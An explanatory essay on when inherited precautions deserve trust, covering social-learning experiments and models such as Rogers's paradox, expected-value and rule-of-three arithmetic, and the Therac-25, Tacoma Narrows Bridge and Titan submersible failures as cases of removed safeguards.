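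Learning was also much easier in both experiments than it is in most safety problems. Every student saw a speed after every try, and the next student saw it too. Bad wheels were obvious within half a minute. A very rare failure would probably not have shown up in a chain's 25 tries, so students would have had no basis for choosing wheels that avoided it.

### Hadza bows

A wheel on a track is unfamiliar to students, so the experiment may understate what people know about tools they depend on. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied one such tool, the bow used by the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania. A bow involves many trade-offs. For instance, a stiffer bow stores more energy but is harder to draw, and the shape and length of the limbs affect both. In 2021 the researchers reported that Hadza men understood some but not all of the mechanics of their bows.

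Henrich discussed the study in a commentary in the same journal, "Is causal inference the secret of our success?" He saw the gaps in the men's knowledge as support for his view that a technology can be better than its makers' understanding of it. Someone on Osiurak's side could equally point to what the men did know. Both readings are compatible with partial knowledge. People who follow an inherited practice can probably explain some of its features and are mistaken or silent about others, so calling the whole practice "opaque" or "understood" hides most of what a reformer needs to find out.

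Bow makers also get quick feedback, because if a change weakens the bow, its arrows fall short the same day. The men's understanding was still incomplete, so there is little reason to expect people to understand a precaution whose failures they never see.

### Copying the useless steps

Experiments suggest that people do not reliably drop steps that do nothing, so an old procedure may contain many of them. These experiments study overimitation, the copying of every step in a demonstration, including those that visibly do nothing. In a well-known 2005 study, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which had no effect, and then used it in another opening to reach the reward.

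Both the chimpanzees and the children copied the whole sequence when the box was opaque. Horner and Whiten then used a transparent box, which showed that the stick in the top hole only hit a barrier. The chimpanzees tended to skip this useless step and go straight for the reward, while the children mostly kept copying it.

Adults overimitate too, according to Henrich's summary of this research in the University of Notre Dame extracts, and the tendency grows with age if the task is opaque enough. People copy useless steps when they are alone, when they think the experiment is over, and even when the experimenter has told them not to. They do it more if the demonstrator is older or more prestigious. Researchers found at least as much faithful copying in the Kalahari Desert as among Western students.

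Henrich regards overimitation as an adaptation to a world full of procedures like cassava processing, where skipping a step that seems pointless can be fatal. He may be right, but people who copy everything preserve useless steps as faithfully as useful ones, as the box experiments show. Overimitation therefore helps explain how a good procedure can last without anyone understanding it, but it also makes it less likely that any particular step matters.

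### Which practices deserve trust

The best evidence for an unexplained practice is that people who gave it up came to harm. Konzo followed when villagers in Zaire shortened the soaking of cassava, and pellagra spread among people who ate maize without treating it with alkali. Such cases are much more informative than a practice's age, because harmful practices such as bloodletting can also be old. Anyone defending an inherited precaution should therefore look for a factory, company or country that stopped following it and find out what happened. If several stopped and nothing changed over a period long enough for the harm to appear, the precaution is probably of little use under their conditions.

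There is also more reason to trust a practice that deals with one particular danger. African and Amazonian methods of processing cassava differ, but the effective ones all break up the root and remove the cyanide. Bloodletting, by contrast, was prescribed for nearly everything. When people recommend the same precaution for many unrelated hazards, it may be popular because it is reassuring.

Results must also have somehow affected what people copied. Someone who eats badly processed cassava may vomit the same day, and a student whose wheel is slow sees its time at once. Chronic poisoning gives a much weaker signal, though over thousands of years healthier families could still have attracted more imitators. The field evidence gives little reason to trust an industrial precaution against a very rare accident merely because the precaution has survived.

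Even when a traditional practice has proved reliable, that is a reason to trust only the whole practice in its own setting. The Tukanoans eat fish with their cassava, and the people of Bas-Zaire eat a dish that forces them to soak it properly. In the flour experiment in Bandundu, an extra night of soaking produced more poison, so it can be badly wrong to assume that most of a procedure gives most of its protection. Banea and colleagues concluded that health workers in such places could just tell people to "stick to grandmother's methods". They added that areas where bitter cassava was new might need more complex measures, since people there had no traditional method to follow.

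## When working it out yourself beats copying: models and arithmetic

Copying inherited methods saves effort because someone else has already done the experimenting. But if everyone copies, nobody experiments, so nobody finds out when the methods stop working. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers used a simple mathematical model to show that copying can spread through a population without making its members more successful on average.

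### Rogers's model

Rogers imagined a species, the snerdwump, whose environment has two possible states, each with its own correct behaviour. A snerdwump gains b units of fitness (reproductive success) if it behaves correctly and loses b if it doesn't. In each generation, something disturbs the environment with probability u, after which it is equally likely to be in either state.

Some snerdwumps are individual learners. They investigate the environment and always find the right behaviour, but investigating uses up a fraction c of the benefit, so they gain b(1 − c). The others are social learners, who copy a random member of the previous generation at no cost. If a share q of the population copies, a copier's average gain is:

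b(1 − q)(1 − u) ÷ (1 − q(1 − u))

Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 points, investigating costs 5, and u is 0.2.

| Share who copy | Copier's average gain | Individual learner's gain | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 75% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| All | 0 | – | 0 |

The first copier does well because everyone in the previous generation had investigated, so the information is only one generation old. Copiers therefore have more offspring than investigators. As copiers become more common, more of them copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Once 75% of the population copies, copiers score no higher than investigators, and copying stops spreading. The average score is then 5 points, the same as before anyone copied. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox.

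The population would be better off if only half of it copied, but copying spreads further because each learner could still gain by it. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes this as a tension between the incentive to copy and the copiers' dependence on those who don't. A population in which everyone copies does worst. In a simulation of evolution in *The forces at hand* (2026), such a population had an average fitness of 16.8, compared with 19.8 when nobody copied.

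### Slow and fast change

Copying is more common when the environment changes slowly. With the same payoffs, 95% of snerdwumps end up copying if the environment switches every 40 generations on average, 75% if it switches every ten, and a third if it switches every five. If it switches every four generations or more often, copying doesn't spread.

Surprisingly, fewer snerdwumps behave correctly in the slower environment. About 76% are right when the environment switches every 40 generations, compared with 81% when it switches every ten. Slow change makes copying so attractive that hardly any snerdwumps investigate, so outdated behaviour lasts longer. By analogy, a settled trade could contain many outdated rules because following the trade's rules is usually safe. Rogers advised some scepticism about such conclusions, since the model is far too simple to describe real cultures. But he suggested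 that it might explain why some foragers' diets fit their surroundings closely. The supply of different foods may change too fast for tradition to be much use, whereas hunting techniques are hard to work out alone and stay useful for longer.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), which applies these ideas to AI models trained on other models' output, distinguishes two kinds of bad copy, a faithful copy of something no longer true and a degraded copy of something that still is. The onion in the varnish was the first kind, since the step was copied accurately but was outdated. The building-site checklists were degraded copies because they had lost the discussion with a supervisor, and it would make more sense to restore that discussion than to abolish the checklists.

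### Copying with a check

Rogers's copiers choose whom to copy at random and never improve on what they copy. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1995 that copying raises a population's average success only if it makes individual learning more accurate or easier. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* repeats this point and finds that Rogers's paradox still holds in a population with people of different ages.

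People can make their own learning more accurate by relying on it only when they have good evidence. The notes in *imitate innovate* describe a later model by Boyd and Richerson, in which people copy others when their own information is poor and learn for themselves when it is good. As copying becomes more common, people demand better evidence before they trust their own experience, so those who trust it make fewer mistakes.

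Newcomers can also choose whom to copy. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) describes a model in which newcomers look at several people, copy a skilled one if they find one, and otherwise try to learn the skill alone. If 30% of people who work alone acquire the skill, a newcomer who looks at five of them has an 83% chance of finding at least one who has it. Copying helps most with skills that are hard to learn alone, but newcomers have to be able to tell who is skilled.

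*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) gives a third solution. Its "critical" learners copy first and investigate only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. With the payoffs in the table, the copied behaviour is right 90% of the time if everyone learns this way. Every learner gets the 10 points, and the one in ten who has to investigate loses 5, so the average gain is 9.5 points, nearly twice what individual learners get.

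Critical learning can work even when individual investigation often fails. In *Model 18*, an online tutorial, individual learners find the right behaviour only half the time, and each generation has a 10% chance that all the old behaviour becomes wrong. A population of critical learners is still right about 91% of the time in the long run, because successes accumulate until the environment changes. Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. It can lose its advantage if people copy very inaccurately, if the environment is highly variable, or if copying takes much more effort than learning alone.

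But critical learners have to notice when a copied behaviour is wrong. The 9.5-point example assumes that they always notice before the mistake harms them, and that they lose no points by checking. If they noticed only one mistake in 20, their average gain would fall to about 2 points, less than the 5 they would get if everyone investigated individually. They would have to notice nearly a fifth of their mistakes to match those 5 points. Mistakes about precautions against rare accidents are especially hard to notice.

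### A tournament of strategies

Rogers compared two of many possible strategies. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010) offered €10,000 for the best strategy and received 104 entries, mostly from academics.

The entries controlled agents in a computer simulation with 100 possible behaviours, a few of which had far higher payoffs than the rest. In each round an agent could try out a new behaviour, observe what another agent was doing, or use a behaviour it already knew. Agents received a payoff only when they used a known behaviour, so learning meant giving up that round's payoff. The payoffs occasionally changed at random, and observers sometimes misread what they saw. Agents with higher average payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their strategy. Strategies first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together.

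Strategies that learned mainly by observing did best. This surprised the organisers, because observing took no less time than trying things out, and in 53% of first-stage observations the observer learned nothing new. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing. When Rendell and colleagues changed it to learn only by trying things out, it came last among the finalists. Against the original, the altered version established itself only when each payoff had a 50% chance of changing every round.

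Copying worked because agents usually used the best behaviour they knew, so an observer saw mostly good behaviours, whereas an agent experimenting alone got a random one. When the organisers stopped agents from favouring their best behaviour, copying did poorly.

Discountmachine also gave less weight to old information, on the assumption that a payoff seen long ago had probably drifted back towards the average. It discounted old payoffs more steeply when the environment was changing fast. For example, suppose an agent saw a behaviour yield 50 points 20 rounds ago, the average behaviour yields 10, and each payoff has a 5% chance of changing per round. There is a 36% chance that the payoff is still 50, so the agent should expect about 24 points.

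When all agents used the same strategy, high-ranking strategies tended to earn less than low-ranking ones, because the heavy copiers had depended on others to discover things. Populations of pure copiers also needed errors to keep their earnings high, since an agent that misread what it saw sometimes hit on a new behaviour. Real people, by contrast, seem to copy too little. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups have found that people in laboratory experiments copy less than would earn them the most.

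### When selection can shape a precaution

The agents in the tournament, like the students with the wheels, saw their results immediately, which is rare with safety precautions. For selection to favour the precautions that work, failures must be visible, frequent and traceable to the missing precaution. Practitioners must also differ in what they do, and the hazard must stay the same long enough for selection to work.

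Suppose 50 companies follow a precaution and 50 don't. If each company without it averages one accident every five years, those 50 will have about 100 accidents in a decade, and the difference will be obvious. If each averages only one accident every 1,000 years, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 50 will have one in that decade. If all 100 companies follow the precaution, there is no group to compare them with, however frequent accidents would be without it.

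People copy more selectively when they can see others' results. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* analyses contests in which programmers could see one another's scores, and half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the current leader's. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* describes a quiz experiment in which people who copied more scored higher if they could see which players were successful or prestigious. The evidence that copying helped was weaker when they couldn't see this.

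However, copying whatever visibly succeeds can eliminate a precaution that works. If companies copy a rival that saved money by dropping a safeguard against a rare accident, the safeguard may disappear from the industry before the first such accident.

### A rule for keeping or dropping

These conditions help people estimate how likely a precaution is to work. They can then compare its expected benefit with its cost and keep it as long as:

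p × r × L > yearly cost

Here p is the chance that the precaution works, r is how many times a year the harm would happen without it, and L is the loss each time. The formula is for a precaution that prevents all of the harm when it works. If it prevents only half, the left side is half as large.

A hypothetical factory stops a production line every week for an inspection nobody can explain. The inspection costs $40,000 a year. The managers think it may prevent an accident that would otherwise happen once in 200 years and cost $20 million. If it works, it saves an average of $100,000 a year (0.005 × $20 million). If it has a 50% chance of working, the expected saving is $50,000 a year, so the factory should keep the inspection. The inspection breaks even at a 40% chance.

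| Chance that the inspection works | Expected yearly saving | Better choice | Yearly value of knowing for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | Drop | $6,000 |
| 20% | $20,000 | Drop | $12,000 |
| 40% | $40,000 | Either | $24,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | Keep | $20,000 |
| 80% | $80,000 | Keep | $8,000 |

The last column shows what the managers would gain by finding out whether the inspection works before they decide. If there is a 50% chance that it works, keeping it without investigating is worth an average of $10,000 a year, which is the expected saving minus the cost. If they knew the answer, they would keep a working inspection, for a net gain of $60,000 a year, and drop a useless one. That is worth an average of $30,000 a year, or $20,000 more than deciding without knowing. If the factory will run for ten more years, they could reasonably spend up to $200,000 on a study that settled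 the question.

Knowledge is worth most near the break-even point, where a wrong choice is most likely to be costly. If the managers are already fairly sure either way, an expensive study is a waste of money. This partly supports Chesterton's advice to find out a fence's purpose before removing it, because asking a retired engineer or reading old accident reports may cost only a few hundred dollars. Once the managers know the purpose, they also know which hazard to look at and can estimate p, r and L better.

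One factory's study could also help every other factory with the same inspection, so each may wait for another to pay for it. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes economic models in which people explore too little because they can learn from others' exploration instead. Experiments have given mixed results on whether people behave this way.

### If the precaution is hard to restore

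The break-even point assumes the managers can reverse their decision. Suppose they think the inspection has only a 30% chance of working, and a study will give a definite answer in a year. Keeping the inspection until then costs $40,000 and prevents an expected loss of $30,000, so keeping it loses them $10,000 on average. If they could restart the inspection for free, they should drop it now and bring it back if the study shows it works.

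But suppose only two technicians know how to do the inspection, and they would leave for other jobs if it were dropped. If the inspection could never be restored, dropping it now would mean a 30% chance of losing $60,000 a year for the remaining nine years, an expected loss of $162,000. The managers should then pay $10,000 to wait. If the inspection could be restored, they should still wait if restoring it would cost more than about $33,000, because a 30% chance of paying that much is an expected cost of about $10,000.

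An accident can also be irreversible. If it would bankrupt the company, L has to include the profits the company would have earned afterwards, because there would be no more good years in which to save money and make up for the accident.

### What a clean record proves

Managers may try to estimate r from how long a factory has gone without an accident. The rule of three gives the limit of what they can learn this way. After n independent trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/n.

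The rule follows from the chance of getting a clean record by luck. If an event has a small probability x in each trial, the chance that it never happens in n trials is (1 − x)ⁿ, or about e^(−nx). This falls to 5% when nx is about 3, so a rate above 3/n would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

After 100 trials without an accident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. SpaceX's 18 flights without a strut failure were compatible with a failure rate of about one in six. To show that an accident happens less than once in 10,000 runs, a company needs about 30,000 runs without one. Ruling out a rate of once in 200 years for the factory's accident would take about 600 accident-free years without the inspection, or ten years at 60 factories. The FAA avoided a similar problem by counting single-engine shutdowns.

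Years when the factory did the inspection can't count towards the 600. Suppose 100 factories have done the inspection for 50 years without an accident. The rule of three puts the accident rate with the inspection below 3 in 5,000 factory-years, but the rate without it could be anything, because the inspection may have prevented 25 accidents or none.

The record does rule out a real danger that the inspection fails to prevent, because the factories would then have had about 25 accidents. Suppose an engineer began by thinking it equally likely that the inspection prevents a real danger, that it fails to prevent one, and that no danger exists. The record eliminates the second possibility, so the chance that the inspection works rises from a third to a half. Someone who says "we have never had an accident, so we can stop inspecting" has therefore drawn the wrong conclusion. A single factory's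 ten clean years would hardly change the engineer's estimates, since it would probably have had no accident in any case.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but factories often share suppliers, software and weather. If the accident happens only in an exceptionally cold winter, 100 factories operating in the same region for ten years have experienced ten winters, not 1,000. The upper bound is then around 30% a year rather than 0.3%. When such a winter comes, many factories may have the accident at once, and their insurers may be unable to pay.

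The loss is also hard to estimate if a few accidents are much worse than the rest. Suppose nine accidents in ten cost $10 million and one in ten costs $1 billion. The average is $109 million, but an industry that has had six accidents has a 53% chance of having had none that cost $1 billion. In that case it would estimate L at $10 million, less than a tenth of the true figure, and drop precautions it ought to keep.

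Finally, the person who decides may not bear all the costs. If the factory's accident would cost its owner $2 million and the neighbours $18 million, an inspection with a 50% chance of working saves the owner an average of only $5,000 a year. The owner would do better to drop it, even though it costs $40,000 a year and saves the owner and neighbours together $50,000. Managers do the opposite when they keep useless forms to avoid blame.

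## What happened when engineers removed inherited safeguards

Experts deciding whether to keep a precaution can badly misjudge how likely it is to work. The makers of a radiation machine, a suspension bridge and a submersible each dropped a safeguard that others in their trade relied on, because they believed something newer would do its job. All three were wrong, and investigators later reconstructed how each decision came about.

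### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a cancer-treatment machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs its history from lawsuits, letters and government files. Some of that history is still missing because nobody officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*.

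The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a target, which took a beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved either the target and a filter (for X-rays) or magnets that spread the beam out (for electrons) into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

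Manufacturers traditionally prevented this with electromechanical interlocks. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had them, along with protective circuits that worked independently of its computer. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of this hardware and relied on software checks instead. Its engineers knew what the interlocks were for, since the Therac-20 used them. Leveson and Turner describe a growing number of companies that thought hardware backups were not worth the expense, or that trusted software more.

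AECL never properly tested whether software could be trusted this way. Its March 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and excluded any remaining ones from the calculation. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification.

AECL installed 11 of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of those patients died from their injuries. Two of the deaths followed treatment in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The University of Washington's *Software Can Kill* records the third, in Yakima, Washington.

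The Tyler accidents are the best understood. In both, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and quickly started the beam. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position, but another had already read the X-ray setting and did not register the change. The first patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose) but got perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The beam overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the screen showed an underdose, and the operator pressed the key to continue treatment. The fault appeared only when someone edited the settings quickly, so an accident became more likely as operators gained practice. The clinic had used the machine for two years and treated more than 500 patients before the first accident.

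The Therac-20 had the same software fault. At a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. Leveson and Turner recount that after the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings, which triggered the same error. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on when this happened. They had been stopping a potentially lethal error ever since the centre acquired the machine, but people there had noticed only the blown fuses and tripped breakers.

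Some of the Therac-25's software came from the Therac-20. Anyone who judged that software by the older machine's lack of injuries would have credited it with safety that the hardware interlocks provided. The Therac-20's blown fuses were better evidence of how safe the software was, much as single-engine shutdowns were for airliners, but nobody had treated them as near misses.

After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, in 1985, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers said it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It then told hospitals that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Hamilton clinic's consultant recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, and in November 1985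 the Canadian regulator asked for one too. AECL did not install one. Four of the six overdoses, including all three fatal ones, came after the regulator's request.

That device alone might not have prevented the deaths in Tyler, where the turntable was in the right position for electrons but the beam was wrong. The sixth overdose, in January 1987, came from a different software fault. After that accident, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, concluded that nobody could rely on software alone to keep the machine safe. According to Leveson and Turner, the FDA asked AECL in February 1987 to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment until the machine had a hardware interlock on the turntable and several software corrections.

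AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the cause. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes a later review that called for ten hardware changes, including interlocks to back up the software's control of the beam's energy and spread. Unlike a bug fix, an independent interlock can also protect patients from bugs that nobody has found.

### A suspension bridge with a thin deck

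The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its 2,800-foot main span was 72 times the width of the deck (39 feet) and 350 times the depth of the solid steel stiffening girders (8 feet). On the Golden Gate Bridge, finished three years earlier, the ratios were about 47 and 168.

Builders had learned from failures to stiffen suspension bridges. Between 1818 and 1889, wind destroyed or badly damaged at least ten of them, including one at Wheeling, in what is now West Virginia, with a span of about 1,000 feet. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied such failures and used weight, deep trusses (open frameworks) and sloping stays to keep the wind from moving the deck. Later engineers kept the trusses but came to see them mainly as a way to spread the load of trains and cars.

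The argument for a thinner deck came from deflection theory, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan published in 1888. Leon Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma span, was its leading user in America. Earlier calculations treated the cables as if they kept their shape when traffic pushed the deck down. Deflection theory allows for the change in shape, and gives the bending that the girder has to resist at any point as:

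M = M₀ − hy − (H + h)d

M₀ is the bending the traffic would cause without the cables. H is the horizontal pull in the cables from the bridge's own weight, and h is the extra pull from the traffic. The cable's sag at that point is y, and d is how far the deck sinks there. Earlier calculations left out the last term. In a long, heavy bridge H is very large, so when the deck sinks even slightly, the cables take over much of the load, and the girder can be far lighter than engineers used to think necessary.

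The theory was right about the George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931 with a span of 3,500 feet and no stiffening truss, and stood without one for about 30 years. In 1933 Moisseiff and a colleague extended the theory to wind that pushes steadily from the side. But neither version covered a deck whose movement in the wind changes the wind's force on it.

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had planned a truss 25 feet deep for Tacoma. Moisseiff's girders made the bridge slimmer and saved several million dollars. Theodore Condron, who reviewed the plans for the federal agency lending the money, thought the deck was too narrow and suggested widening it to 52 feet. He yielded, largely because of Moisseiff's reputation.

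Workers felt the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge rise and fall before it opened. Engineers tied the side spans to concrete blocks, but the cables snapped. They then tried stays and hydraulic buffers, which did not stop the motion. Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington tested models and proposed cutting holes in the girders or covering them with curved plates. The bridge fell a few days later, before anyone could try either remedy. That morning the deck had begun to twist as well as move up and down. The twisting changed how the wind struck the deck, which added energy to the motion until the main span broke apart. No people died, but a dog left in a car was killed.

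Three engineers, Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff, investigated the failure for the federal government. They reported in 1941 that the bridge could safely have carried all the steady loads that designers normally considered, including wind. It failed because it was so flexible. They also found that engineers had not realised the forces that wrecked the small, light bridges of the previous century could affect such a large one.

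The reason for stiffening was on record, but the profession thought it no longer applied. This was a fair conclusion about the George Washington Bridge, whose deck was 106 feet wide and weighed several times as much per foot as the deck of the later Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Deflection theory then encouraged Moisseiff to make the Tacoma Narrows Bridge very long but also light and narrow, which brought back the danger that stiffening had guarded against.

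The replacement Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1950. It had the same span as the first but was 60 feet wide, with open trusses 33 feet deep. Engineers had tested its design in a wind tunnel, and such tests became normal for large suspension bridges. Later tests showed that deep trusses were only one way to deal with the wind. Britain's Severn Bridge, opened in 1966, has a span of 3,240 feet and a streamlined deck that air flows around smoothly. The deck is 10 feet deep, almost as thin for its length as that of the first Tacoma bridge. The Severn's designers also gave up the truss, but unlike Tacoma's, they had tested what replaced it.

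### A submersible without a classification society

A classification society is an independent organisation that sets standards for ships, checks their plans, watches critical tests and reinspects the vessels periodically. The American company OceanGate did not use one for the Titan, a submersible built to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. On 18 June 2023 the Titan imploded on its way down, killing all five people on board, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

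OceanGate knew the purpose of classification, since a society had classed its first submersible and the company at first planned the same for the Titan. It dropped that plan in 2018, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). A former director of engineering recalled that Rush was under great financial pressure and thought the process would take too long.

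The company gave other reasons in public. OceanGate's *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019) argues that approving a new kind of design can take years, and that educating outsiders about every innovation before real-world testing is "anathema to rapid innovation". It names SpaceX as one company that relies on inside experts instead. It also argues that operators, not mechanical failures, cause the vast majority of marine accidents, and that classification does little about bad operators.

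The point about accidents is weak. OceanGate's own post says that most major marine operators require classed vessels, so hulls may seldom fail partly because classification societies reject weak ones. The complaint about delay had more substance, because no standard existed for a carbon-fibre hull like the Titan's. However, the National Transportation Safety Board notes that the societies have a procedure for new technology. Lahey, who builds submersibles, goes further in *Statement of Patrick Lahey*, written for a US House committee. He thinks the Titan could never have passed, because a material that weakens with normal use is unacceptable for a hull with people inside.

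Most deep-diving submersibles have spherical hulls of steel or titanium. The Titan had a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end, which Rush chose because it was lighter, easier to transport and able to carry more people. The calculated strength of this design was very different from what tests found:

| Design | Calculated implosion depth | What happened in tests |
|---|---|---|
| First hull | About 13,200 m | A one-third-scale model imploded at about 4,200 m, and the full-sized hull cracked after dives as deep as 4,000 m |
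| Second hull | About 7,500 m | One model imploded at 2,800 m, and OceanGate stopped testing another at 2,500 m because it was about to fail |

The Titanic wreck lies at about 3,800 metres. After the second pair of models failed, OceanGate changed the manufacturing process and built a new full-sized hull. It tested this hull in a pressure chamber to the equivalent of 4,200 metres. That was only 9% deeper than the planned dives, although the company had originally wanted a safety factor of 2.25. The test also could not show how many dives the hull would survive.

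OceanGate relied on sensors to warn it if the hull weakened. They recorded the sounds of cracking fibres and measured how the hull deformed under pressure. The company promised in a post that the sensors would reveal damage "well before situations become life-threatening". The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible Implosion and Loss of Life* (2026) found that nobody had tested whether the sound alarm would consistently give the crew enough time to surface. The alarm counted cracks only during a dive and restarted from zero on the next, so it could not track damage that built up over a season.

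In 2018 dozens of people from the submersible industry signed a letter warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. They never formally sent it, but he received a copy. Outside reports that David Lochridge, OceanGate's former director of marine operations, urged the company to have a classification society inspect the vessel. Rob McCallum, who ran an expedition company, made a similar plea by email. Rush replied that he was tired of people in the industry using safety arguments to stop innovation, according to Fortune (2023). When the first hull cracked in 2019, the director of engineering refused to approve that summer's expedition. OceanGate canceled the expedition and scrapped the hull, but it also dismissed him soon after his refusal.

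The second hull then reached the depth of the wreck 13 times without imploding. Even if the dives had been independent trials, this record would have been compatible with a failure rate of about one in five. The Canadian investigators concluded that damage had probably accumulated with each dive, so each dive may have made the next more dangerous.

On 15 July 2022, as the Titan came up from the wreck, people inside it and in a boat on the surface heard a loud bang. The National Transportation Safety Board believes that layers of the hull had separated, and that OceanGate should have taken the Titan out of service immediately. Rush looked at the sensor data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The Titan went to the wreck twice more that month. OceanGate then left it outdoors in Newfoundland for part of the winter. Courthouse News, summarising the US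 Coast Guard's 2025 report, attributes this to financial pressure. The hull gave way on the Titan's next deep dive, 11 months after the bang.

The Coast Guard singled out Rush as a major reason for the disaster, according to *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025). Dockwalk reports that the Coast Guard also found that OceanGate had deliberately avoided regulation, and that Boeing and a University of Washington laboratory had stopped working with the company when it ignored their advice on testing and safety. The National Transportation Safety Board named poor engineering as the probable cause, and said that voluntary guidance and weak US rules had contributed by leaving the company free to ignore industry standards.

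OceanGate has suspended its operations, so any safeguard has to come from governments. American and Canadian investigators want the International Maritime Organization's guidelines on passenger submersibles to become binding. Canada's transport department published a bulletin of requirements for submersibles in April 2026. Two months later, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada pointed out that the bulletin is not enforceable and recommended making compliance with the international guidelines compulsory for submersibles that operate in Canadian waters or use Canadian support ships. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Japan already require classification.

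### Knowing the purpose was not enough

AECL and OceanGate could both have passed Chesterton's test, because they knew why the safeguard existed. Moisseiff's case is less clear, because engineers could read about the earlier wind failures but had stopped thinking of stiffness as a protection against wind. All three designers wrongly expected the new arrangement to do the old one's job. Understanding a precaution's purpose is therefore not enough reason to drop it.

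Moisseiff and AECL went wrong in different ways, and different checks would have helped. Moisseiff applied a theory that was correct for steady loads to a bridge light enough for the wind to set in motion. An early wind-tunnel test might have revealed the problem, but more careful arithmetic would not have. AECL assumed its software was reliable, then excluded software errors from the analysis that should have examined this assumption. It could have looked for such errors by running the program on a machine that still had interlocks and investigating each time an interlock was triggered.

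OceanGate already had test results that contradicted its calculations, but it had nobody with the power to stop the project. If its director of engineering refused to sign, Rush could dismiss him. A classification society could have withheld its certificate, although in most places OceanGate could legally have gone ahead without one. Outside review can also fail if the reviewer is too deferential, as Condron was at Tacoma.

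In all three cases there was time to act after the first sign of trouble in service. The first Therac-25 overdose came more than nine months before the first fatal one, and the Tacoma deck was moving over four months before it fell. If AECL and OceanGate had stopped at the first sign, nobody would have died from a Therac-25 overdose or on the Titan. Removing safeguards and restoring the necessary ones would still not have been a reliable method, because the signs were easy to misread. The Therac-25's screen showed an underdose, and AECL told the Tyler hospital that it knew of no other overdoses. On the Titan, staff told passengers that the bang was the hull shifting in its metal frame.

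### The removals that nobody investigated

These cases cannot show how often removing a safeguard goes wrong, because they are famous for ending in disaster. When engineers remove a safeguard and nothing happens, nobody opens an inquiry, and often nobody records the removal.

The resulting distortion can be very large. Suppose engineers remove 1,000 safeguards, and ten of the removals lead to disaster. Investigators publish reports on nine of the disasters, while about ten of the 990 harmless removals are published. Someone who read every published case would think that removal leads to disaster almost half the time, when the true rate is 1%.

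Harmless removals are easy to find. The George Washington Bridge did well without a truss. The Bronx–Whitestone Bridge in New York and the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine both opened in 1939 with shallow girders. Their decks moved in the wind as Tacoma's did, but engineers stiffened them and neither bridge fell. Thinner boiler walls and longer flights by twin-engine airliners also worked out well, though in those cases engineers had replaced the protection they gave up.

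All six known Therac-25 overdoses happened at four clinics, so most of the 11 machines have no recorded victims. Staff at the other clinics would have had good reason to think that software had successfully replaced the hardware interlocks. In 1993 Leveson and Turner wrote that software was also replacing hardware safeguards in airliners, nuclear power plants and weapons. Decades later, Leveson added in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Neither article counts how many of these changes caused harm, so they don't show whether the Therac-25 was typical or a rare exception.

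Some harmful removals go unrecorded too. Leveson and Turner cite US government auditors who found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. The agency apparently did not learn of the Marietta overdose until after the accidents in Tyler. A bridge collapse is obvious, but a machine that injures seriously ill patients one at a time may escape suspicion for years. Published accidents therefore overstate the danger of removing safeguards in some fields and may understate it in others.

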